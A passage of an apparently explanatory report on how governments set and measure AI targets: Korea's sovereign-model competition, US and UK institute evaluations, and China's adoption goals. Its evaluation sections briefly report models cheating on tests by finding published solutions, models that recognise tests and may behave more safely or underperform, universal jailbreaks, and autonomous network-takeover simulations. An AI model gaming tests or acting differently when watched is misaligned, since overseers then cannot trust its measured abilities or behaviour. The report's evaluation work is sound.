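Brand recognition alone is still a weak explanation for so large a gap. Upstage is a start-up too, and citizens rated it almost as highly as the two large companies. The start-up heads, who know the industry well and should care less about household names, were about as unimpressed with Motif as the public was. More likely, the panels were partly rating the websites. The same model can seem much better or worse depending on the software around it, and a team of 30 has fewer people to work on it. The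 ministry could test both explanations by offering every model through the same plain website with the names hidden.

Whether usability should count at all depends on the project's purpose. A ministry official said that real services were among its goals, while one AI expert told Kim that a government that mainly wants usability could use a freely downloadable model. Both positions are reasonable, but a user rating of Korean websites doesn't measure how close Korea is to 95% of the world's best. Only the 25 index points related directly to that target, and teams did not need to reach 95%, or any other share, to advance. LG advanced with about half the leading model's index score.

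### Did Motif train for the test?

Others suspected the opposite, that Motif's index score was too high. Korean commentators discussed "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on known benchmarks, which a developer can do without copying any of the questions. Segye Ilbo noted that an American company, AfterQuery, sells datasets and training environments for specific kinds of tasks and advertises the benchmark gains.

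The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company said it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, where a model learns a particular test rather than the skill it is meant to measure. The ministry accepted this and did not adjust Motif's score.

That answer makes crude cheating less likely, but it can't settle the matter. An outside tester can look for warning signs, such as a model that does much worse on private questions than on public ones, but at the time private tests made up only 20% of the index. Training for a test also isn't always a problem, since a developer who wants a model to write good code will train it on many coding tasks.

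Motif's last place on the NIA test, which Kim (2026) described as confidential in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*, does not necessarily support the suspicion. Motif's raw score was only 4% below the top one, and the two tests cover different subjects. A model that is excellent at coding and average at Korean would produce the same pattern without any tricks.

### How far Korea missed

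When Artificial Analysis published the results on 13 August, the leading models were Anthropic's Claude Opus with 63 points, its Fable 5 with 62 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 with 61. A Korean model would have needed more than 57 points to meet the target, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), but the best one scored 47.

The exact threshold depends on which models count as "the top models". It is 58.0 if the comparison score is 61, and 59.9 if it is 63. Motif reached 75% of the leading model's score, Upstage 59%, SK Telecom 56% and LG 49%. None of them would meet the target under any reasonable choice among the leading models.

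Motif's result was nevertheless impressive for its resources. Its model ranked tenth in the world and highest among those from outside the United States and China. In October, Ryu said that the competition had helped a Korean model reach third place globally on the Artificial Analysis rankings, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. In August, however, Korea ranked third as a country, and Motif's model, which the ministry had just eliminated, had contributed most to that rank.

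Korea also trailed China. Two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 53 that month, according to the programmer Willison (2026). Another Chinese model, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 52 with 27 billion weights, compared with 314 billion in Motif's model.

### Progress toward a moving target

South Korea's target rises as the best models improve, so a lab can make large gains and still miss it. Upstage's new model, Solar Pro 4, scored 42 in August, triple the 14 scored by the model it replaced, according to Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026). That was still at least 15 points below the target.

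If the top score stayed at 63, Motif would need to gain 12.5 points to reach 95% of it. If the top score rose to 73, Motif would need to gain 22 points. Two Korean companies would have met a fixed target of 40 in August, but that target would mean little once scores of 40 became common.

A relative target can also become easier to meet even if weaker models aren't catching up in capability. Once the leading models get nearly every test question right, their scores can barely rise, while weaker models' scores continue to approach them. Companies that publish indices prevent this by replacing old tests with harder ones, but then the old and new scores are no longer comparable.

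Artificial Analysis revised its index twice between August and December. Version 4.2, released on 4 September, doubled the share of private tests to 40% and added a test of office-style work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had been behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the day before, moved up to second place. In an interview with 장 (2026), *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron denied that the change was a response to the argument over Motif, saying the index has to change because what models can do keeps changing.

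By December the company was using version 5.0.2, and Solar Pro 4 scored 14 points, down from 42 in August. The newer tests may be harder or cover skills Upstage had not concentrated on, so the lower score doesn't mean the model had become worse. Part of the drop could also be because the August score overstated the model's ability, but nobody can tell from the two totals.

The index version also affects the 95% calculation. Solar Pro 4 had about two-thirds of the leader's score in August and about a fifth in December. Newer leading models account for some of the fall, but the change of tests probably matters more. A model's settings can also change the threshold. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 5 of the index only at its most expensive setting and tied with its rivals at 62 at the next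 setting down.

One way around the problem is to measure the gap in time. According to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka takes a newly released open model's score on a separate, fixed index and looks up when a commercial model first reached it. Raschka finds that leading open models are usually two to six months behind. A target of "no more than six months behind" would still move with the frontier, but it would be easier to interpret than 95% of a score.

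The ministry also uses "moving target" more loosely, to mean that it revises the criteria every six months in consultation with the teams. This keeps the tests current and gives the teams little ground to complain later, but it makes the rounds impossible to compare. LG fell from 90.2 points to 69.0 between January and August, and from first place on the benchmarks to last on the main index, though its new model may well have been better than its old one. A government can still check a target that rises with the frontier, as long as it doesn't also change the measure each time.

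### One goal becomes two programmes

The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, accepted in August that the evaluation method needed a fundamental rethink, because it was a year and a half old and AI was changing every three to six months. On 2 October the ministry announced that it would continue the existing competition but focus it more on industrial use. A separate programme would try to build a frontier model.

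The government requested 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for the new programme in the 2027 budget, ten times the original project's $350 million. Of this, 3.85 trillion won was for computing power, though the government had no specific plan yet for who would get it. Ryu said that AI had been improving much faster since April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, and that experts from AI companies agreed Korea should concentrate its resources instead of dividing them among several teams.

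The new goal is lower than the old one in one respect. In an interview reported by 안 (2026) in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Ryu said it was unrealistic to aim to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and suggested a model close to the best Chinese ones. In August, a Korean model level with GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro would have had 84% of the leader's score, meeting the new goal but missing the old target by about five points.

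This may be a more sensible ambition, but it is harder to check because "close to" doesn't specify a number. Ryu said the ministry was still asking experts what level of performance would justify the money. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University made a similar objection in The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Choi pointed out that the original project had also aimed to build a frontier model, and that next year's frontier will be different from today's, so the government needs to say clearly what it wants to achieve.

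LG, SK Telecom and Upstage will face the third evaluation in February 2027, when the ministry plans to choose the final two teams. In October it was still discussing the criteria with the companies. Bae told the National Assembly that the aim was now to bring their models closer to the open models in use around the world. If the ministry wants to report progress as well as choose teams, it could rerun the August models on the February tests. It would then have at least one comparison in which only the models had changed.

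### The claim that "AI for Everyone" reaches 90%

The government is also preparing a free AI service for the whole population, called "AI for Everyone" or "AI for All" in English-language reports. Teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are building it, and it is due to open on 15 December 2026. On 1 December, Bae told the Cabinet that it had reached 90% of the performance of the paid versions of foreign services, according to OhmyNews' *'모두의 AI', 외산 유료 버전 90% 성능 무료로"... 15일 출시*. Mediafax's *Coreea de Sud lansează un serviciu național gratuit de inteligență artificială*, citing the Yonhap news agency, gives the figure as "over 90%". Neither article quotes him naming a foreign service or a test. The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reported on 2 December that the ministry had not finished its final review of the services.

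On 3 December the Korean trade publication The Elec compared the claim with scores on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the Chinese site IThome. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 14 points, KT's Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro scored 11, SK Telecom's A.X-K2 scored 9 and LG's K-EXAONE scored 8. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66, so these four Korean models had 12% to 21% of its score.

They also did poorly against comparable models. The median score for models similar to KT's was 31. KT's model generated 314 million tokens during the tests, almost four times the median for similar models, and Solar Pro 4 took an average of 50 minutes per task, compared with 6.8 minutes for similar models. Motif wasn't on the list. A new score for its August model would have been informative, because Motif could hardly have trained that model for tests introduced later.

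These numbers cast doubt on Bae's claim but don't refute it, because he was talking about a service and the index measures models. A service can add web search, links to government systems and other software to a model. It can also use several models and send each request to whichever suits it best. Most people will ask "AI for Everyone" for help with letters and tax forms, while the index largely tests difficult technical work.

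Suppose people send 100 requests, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. A paid foreign service handles 78 of the easy ones and 14 of the hard ones, 92 in all. A Korean model handles 74 and 3, 77 in all. The Korean model is 21% as good as the foreign service on the hard requests and 84% as good on the whole set. If a Korean service uses the Korean model for the easy requests and passes the hard ones to the foreign service, it handles 88, which is 96% as good, although the Korean model hasn't improved.

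The project's rules allow foreign models only for a minimum of necessary functions, and the government won't pay for their use. At least 50% of the models used must be Korean ones that meet the sovereign project's standard, and at least 30% must be Korean models from companies other than the one running the service, according to Seoul Shinmun's *정부, 전국민 사용할 ‘모두의 AI’ 만든다…연내 출시 목표* (2026). IThome reads the 30% as coming on top of the 50%, which would leave at most 20% for foreign models. If the two shares can overlap, foreign models could in principle make up as much as half.

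The 90% figure could also have come from user ratings. If the citizens who rated the Korean models in August had given a foreign chatbot an average of 4.2 out of 5, LG's 3.79 would have been 90% of that score. This ratio would be a fair measure of how much people liked the two services, but few listeners would understand "90% of the performance" that way.

An unnamed industry source quoted in the article asked the government to publish which foreign models it used for comparison, how it arrived at 90%, and how much the services relied on foreign models during the test. The reliance figure matters most, because the project is meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI. The companies running the services could probably supply it easily, since they need to record which model answers each request to bill the government for use of the Korean models.

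## How American and British state institutes measure the frontier

The United States and the United Kingdom have state institutes that test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date), whereas South Korea hired a private company to run its main test. The institutes mainly test whether these models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. Neither institute has a capability target to check, but the American one has begun to report how many months China is behind, and a government could easily turn that number into a target.

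### Two institutes that need permission

The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on its evaluations of Chinese models, and then gave it its current name in autumn 2026.

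No statute establishes the centre, though a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre works through voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

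The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI tested over 30 models in its first two years, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Like CAISI, its American counterpart, it has no direct regulatory powers, but it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

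Without legal powers, both institutes need a company's consent to test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off. They don't need consent for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. CAISI tested several Chinese models and ran two of them on servers it rented, rather than through the developers' services. It can therefore examine many Chinese models in detail without the developers' help, but it has to ask American companies for the same access.

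An executive order of June 2026 kept the government's early access to AI models voluntary. It told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and to design a framework for developers to offer that access for up to 30 days (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A bill introduced in November would instead require developers to let the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Either arrangement could give officials better information, but the public can't use a classified score to check whether a target has been met.

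### What AISI found

UK AISI at first shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a public overview of two years of testing. The tests covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. They also completed more than 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour. Safeguards improved too. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request, within minutes on earlier models but needed several hours on a later generation.

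AISI has since tested newer models on whole attacks as well as short exercises. One of its simulations, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 computers that an attacker must take over in 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had completed the simulation by July 2026, the most reliable in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed it once in 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

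The simulation is easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody defends the network, setting off an alarm has no penalty, and the designers built in a path to the end. Finishing the simulation shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once it has a way in.

### The time horizon

A success rate depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. "50% of apprentice-level tasks" means little to anyone who doesn't know what an apprentice does, and the rate stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. In 2025, METR, a non-profit evaluator, introduced an alternative called the task-completion time horizon. It describes a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

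Evaluators first time people on each task, or estimate the time, and then have the model attempt the same tasks. They fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, to the model's successes and failures:

- probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the horizon, and *β* measures how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. A task as long as the horizon has *t*/*h* = 1, so the probability of success is one half.

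Suppose that three invented models each make 100 attempts at tasks of four lengths:

| Human time | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 84 | 94 | 99 |
| 30 minutes | 63 | 84 | 98 |
| 2 hours | 37 | 63 | 94 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 37 | 84 |
| **50% horizon** | **1 hour** | **4 hours** | **64 hours** |

Model A succeeds 63 times on half-hour tasks and 37 times on two-hour tasks, so its curve crosses 50% at one hour, which is double the shorter length and half the longer one. In all three models *β* is about 0.8, so the odds of success fall to a third each time task length quadruples. If model B came out eight months after model A, the horizon doubled twice in that time, or once every four months.

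A model with a one-hour horizon fails half the time on hour-long tasks, so it can't be trusted with an hour's work. An employer who needs 80% reliability could give model A only tasks of up to about 10 minutes, and model B tasks of up to about 42 minutes.

Horizon estimates become unreliable when the tasks are too easy for the model. Model C's horizon of 64 hours is eight times as long as the longest task it was given, so the figure depends entirely on the curve continuing in the same way. With the same *β*, success on 90% of the eight-hour tasks instead of 84% would double the horizon to 128 hours, and a few badly written tasks could change the success rate by that much. Adding longer tasks would fix this, but a 64-hour task takes a person eight full working days, and evaluators need many such tasks.

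In 2026 UK AISI reported that the length of tasks models could complete in its narrow set of cyber tests was doubling every few months, that the doubling had become faster, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. These tasks have a clear end point, so the same models may not be able to complete tasks as long in work where success is harder to define, such as running a ministry's procurement.

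### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025, under President Trump's AI Action Plan. The first covered several DeepSeek models and found them behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST. In November CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American models. The following May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

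The latest full evaluation is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came two weeks later but covered only cyber. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months.

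The individual scores, in per cent, differ much more on some tests than on others:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, secret) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench (cyber, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
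| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The models now score about the same on the maths test, which is set at the level of advanced high school competitions, so anyone who looked only at that row would conclude that China had caught up.

The two software tests are more informative. In SWE-Bench Verified, models repair faults that users reported in real open-source programs. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps secret, they rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 reached 84% of Mythos Preview's score on the public test but only 52% on the secret one. Contamination could explain this gap, but the gap doesn't prove it, because Opus 4.8 also dropped, from 97% to 76%. PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from very strong ones.

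Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

### One scale for different tests

To compare models over several years, CAISI has to combine tests that not every model took. Averages won't work, because a model that took only the hard tests would look worse than one that took only the easy ones. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the probability of success depends only on the difference between the two:

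- odds of success = 10^((*ability* − *difficulty*) / 400)

The 400 sets the size of a point, so a model 400 points above another has ten times its odds of success on any task. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its odds of success are even.

Suppose there is an old test of difficulty 500 and a newer, harder one. Model X took only the old test, model Y took only the new one, and model L took both:

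| | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 76% | not taken | 700 |
| Model L | 91% | 24% | 900 |
| Model Y | not taken | 50% | 1,100 |

Model L succeeds 91% of the time on the old test, which is odds of 10 to 1. This puts its rating at 900, 400 points above the test's difficulty. It succeeds only 24% of the time on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be about 200 points above model L's rating, at 1,100. Model Y succeeds half the time on the new test, so its rating is also 1,100. That is 400 points higher than model X's rating, although the two models never took the same test. Model Y should succeed about 97% of the time on the old test.

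The comparison is possible only because model L took both tests. Without a shared model, nobody could tell how much harder the new test was. The example treats every question in a test as equally difficult, whereas CAISI estimates a difficulty for each task. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same principle for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but it estimates difficulty for whole benchmarks rather than individual tasks, and also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones.

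An index like this is less affected by saturated tests than an average is, because evaluators can add harder tests and keep the old results. But a saturated test can still distort it. A model that improves from 50% to 51% on one test gains 7 points from that test alone, while a model that improves from 98% to 99% gains about 120. On a 100-question test, the larger gain would come from a single question, perhaps one with a wrong answer key. At 100% the odds of a correct answer are infinite, so the test shows only that the model's ability is above the range it can measure.

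The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. GLM-5.2's shorter lag in cyber shows that one number can't describe a model fully, which is why CAISI fits a separate cyber scale.

### From points to months

In May, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's. On tasks where DeepSeek succeeded half the time, GPT-5.5 should have succeeded 93% of the time.

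CAISI expresses the gap in months much as Raschka does, by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a straight trend line through each country's successive best models and measures the horizontal distance between the two lines. This second estimate, which depends less on any one release, was also about eight months.

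Random error has little effect on the result. American models had gained about 460 points in roughly eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so CAISI's 28-point margin of error for DeepSeek equals about half a month. The choice of tests matters far more. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier. On the tests CAISI chose before seeing the results, the gap was eight months.

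For the same reason, the fall in the gap from eight months in May to six in July is weak evidence that China was catching up. The May index included abstract reasoning, and on a largely secret test of it DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The July index dropped that subject and added a new cyber test. GLM-5.2 may well have narrowed the gap, but CAISI could have shown this more clearly by also publishing a July result based on the May tests.

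Epoch's results are similar. An Epoch report put GLM-5.3, a model from August, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Two organisations with different tests roughly agree, which is reassuring, although they compared different models and both rely partly on well-known public benchmarks.

A lag in months describes the past and doesn't predict when the follower will catch up. It can also stay the same while the difference in ability grows. If the leader gains 50 points a month, a six-month lag is 300 points, and the leader has 5.6 times the follower's odds. If both countries then speed up to 100 points a month, a six-month lag is 600 points, and the leader has 32 times the follower's odds.

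### What can make a score wrong

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, such as writing good instructions and giving it suitable tools and enough time. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the three maths tests and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. The prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did, since on each test fewer than four points separated the best and worst of the five models CAISI listed.

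CAISI uses the settings each developer recommends and gives all models the same software and comparable token budgets. It also reproduces one or two of the developer's published results to check that it has set up the model properly. These steps make the comparison fairer, but an equal budget can still favour a model that uses fewer tokens. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and budgets. A score is best read as a lower bound on what a model can do with a given amount of help.

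The software around the model can make an even larger difference. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one, as thezvi reported. The first score is more useful for predicting what a customer with good software could achieve, and the second for comparing models on equal terms.

Safeguards can also lower a model's score by making it refuse tasks. For the capability tests, American companies let CAISI use versions of their models without the outer layer of safeguards, such as separate filters. These versions still had the refusals trained into the models. Without this access, CAISI might have underestimated what an American model could do because its safeguards blocked the tasks.

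Models can also get the right result by cheating. For example, an agent with internet access might find a published solution instead of working one out. CAISI has published a write-up on how models cheat in such tests. A careful tester now has to read records of what the model did as well as count successes.

CAISI uses held-out tests such as PortBench to guard against memorised answers. Scale AI has built another with CAISI, a 600-question chemistry test called DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

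But a model may recognise that it is being tested even when every question is new. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi, reported more signs of this than in its predecessor. A model that recognises a test could behave more safely than it would with ordinary users, or perform below its ability. Keeping the test secret doesn't solve this, because a simulated office full of invented emails can look artificial even on first encounter. More realistic tests should help, though they cost more to build.

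Finally, the comparison may leave out the strongest models. CAISI's May chart included only publicly released models, and companies often have stronger ones in-house. The institutes' agreements partly address this by allowing testing before release, but the public seldom sees the results. CAISI has even less access to unreleased Chinese models. When it tested Kimi K3 with AISI, Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a few cyber tests. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which made it uncertain.

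### Could a national lead be a target?

The AI Action Plan describes a race for global dominance but doesn't specify how large a lead would count as winning. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Qian concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Qian also argued that many people judge the race by China's talent, electricity and data, so they keep believing that China is winning even though the Epoch index consistently shows it well behind.

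A target such as "at least nine months ahead" would be more precise, but the result would depend on the measure. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October 2026, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. In November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index had 47 points and the leader had 65, a gap of 28%. China would have met South Korea's 95% standard on LiveBench but fallen far short of it on the Artificial Analysis index.

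Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

A country can also increase its lead without improving its own models. Tom's Hardware reported that limits on China's access to rented chips, and a crackdown on training with the outputs of American models, could widen the gap to nine months. That might count as success if the goal is security against China, but it shouldn't if the goal is better AI for Americans.

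The Trump administration delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. If only released models count, each month of such a delay could take up to a month off the measured lead, even though the model would be just as capable. Officials who want to protect that lead would then have a reason to shorten safety reviews.

Choosing who does the measuring is just as difficult. CAISI is independent of Z.ai and DeepSeek, but if the target were America's lead, it would be measuring its own government's performance. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". A year later, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported the 3% gap as the lowest on record. Each side could choose a number that suited its government without having to invent one.

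The White House can also control what CAISI publishes. In June 2026 officials told the centre to stop issuing public assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The July evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared, but by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and had been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported. The centre has continued some work on methods, and on 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

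Britain's AISI would be a more independent judge of whether the United States leads, and it already has the staff and methods. But it depends on American companies for access to their best models, and it might lose that access if it embarrassed the US government. Private groups such as Epoch can publish freely, but they usually have to wait until a model is released to test it.

Scores for open-weight models are fairly easy to check independently. CAISI could publish its prompts, settings and task-level results, and AISI or a university could download the same weights and repeat a sample of the public tests. That would check a Chinese open-weight model's score. Checking the American score used to calculate the lead would still depend on companies that can change or withdraw a model at any time.

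## China's target of 70% use of AI devices and agents

American and British evaluators test what AI models can do. China's best-known AI targets concern how widely people and organisations use them.

In 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a policy usually called "AI Plus". It calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sets no percentage for 2035.

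### What the 70% could be a share of

The State Council did not define "penetration" or its denominator, or specify how often people must use AI to count toward the target or who should measure it. It asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning commission, to coordinate the policy, and told regions to adapt it to local conditions.

The Chinese wording is broader than most English versions. In Chinese, the rate covers "applications such as" new-generation devices and agents, so software other than agents might also count. Both targets use the same Chinese word, *pujilü*, but the English translators rendered it as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, which could give the false impression that the measure changes.

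The State Council's examples of devices include connected cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. Even if everyone agreed on which products were AI devices, officials could combine the ownership figures for each product in several ways. Suppose that 40% of people have an AI phone, 30% an AI speaker and 20% a car with an AI assistant, and that owning one doesn't make a person more or less likely to own another. Then 66% of people own at least one of these devices, and 2% own all three.

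Another choice is whether to count devices sold or devices in use. Suppose every phone lasts four years, sales are steady, and AI phones made up 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of sales in the last four years. AI phones would then be 70% of the latest year's sales but only 40% of phones in use. The Chinese car industry usually reports electric car penetration as a share of new sales, so officials could defend using the 70% figure. Neither figure would measure how many owners had ever opened the AI assistant.

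Press reports interpreted the target differently. Coinlive's *China Sets Ambitious AI Goal Of 70 Percent Adoption By 2027* described it as 70% of the population, or 980 million people, "regularly interacting" with AI. That is 70% of 1.4 billion, but the State Council never mentioned the population. An article on the news site Huanqiu said the target covered agents and other applications, but left out devices. Excluding devices would make the target much harder to meet, since most people already have a phone that they will eventually replace. The trade newspaper China Electronics News (2025) called the 70% an "optimistic estimate", which makes it a forecast instead of a goal.

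The officials who presented the policy do not seem to have settled what its percentages mean. Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025) reports that at a briefing three days after the policy's release, one NDRC official called the next year or two a "critical window" for deploying AI. Another promised plans for each sector and faster work on standards for sharing data and making models work together. But the report gives the policy's percentages without defining them.

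Chinese ministries have written more precise targets for other technologies. An earlier plan for 5G mobile networks called for more than 85% of individual users and 45% of large and medium-sized industrial firms to use 5G by the end of 2027, according to the technology site Jiwei. Precise targets were easier to write for 5G because a technical standard defines a 5G connection and phone companies have records of their subscribers.

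### Six figures published in 2026

Officials and state media have since published several numbers that might bear on the target:

| Figure | Origin | Group | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | NDRC official, July | Unnamed "key industries" | AI "penetration" |
| Over 30% | Industry ministry official, July | Larger manufacturers | Applying AI technology |
| 40.3% | Unnamed survey, first half of the year | Enterprises | Adopting agents |
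| 499 million | Unnamed source, first half of the year | People | Using AI-native apps each month |
| 4.95 million | Report on computing power, September | Agents | Being active |
| Hundreds of trillions | Statistics bureau, July | Tokens per day | Processing by AI models |

Only the first figure is above 70%. It appeared in ET Net's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026), a Hong Kong news report that doesn't list the industries or give a method. The 80% could mean that 80% of firms in the key industries use AI, or that AI has reached 80% of the industries. If a country had ten key industries of 100 firms each, and one firm in each of eight industries used AI, the figure would be 0.8% by the first definition and 80% by the second.

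The industry ministry's figure has a clearer denominator, at least in Chinese. Sing Tao Headline's *国产AI下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports that the ministry's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, referred to manufacturers "above designated size". In Chinese industrial statistics, this generally means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million). Global Times' English-language *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) described the group as "major large and medium-sized enterprises", which excludes small firms that meet the revenue threshold and includes banks, shops and hotels.

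Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the share of enterprises using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026, and that monthly users of AI-native apps rose by 85.4% in a year. It attributed the enterprise figures to "survey data" and the app figure to "relevant data", so a reader can't find out who was asked or how.

The enterprise figure looks odd beside the ministry's. Agents are a kind of AI, so within any one group of firms, no more can use agents than use AI. Yet 40.3% of enterprises supposedly use agents, while only a little over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI at all. Both can be right if the groups differ, as in this invented economy:

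| Industry | Firms | Using any AI | Using agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 600 | 190 (32%) | 150 (25%) |
| Finance, software and telecoms | 200 | 170 (85%) | 150 (75%) |
| Other | 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **480 (48%)** | **400 (40%)** |

If the government defines its key industries as finance, software and telecoms, it can correctly report 85%, 32% and 40% in the same year. The real Chinese surveys may also have used different definitions of AI, or asked firms that were unusually interested in it.

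The 499 million app users make up about 36% of China's population. "AI-native" normally refers to apps built around AI, such as chatbots, so the count probably leaves out people who use AI only through a search engine, a messaging app or their phone's assistant. It may include many people who chat with a model but have never given an agent a task.

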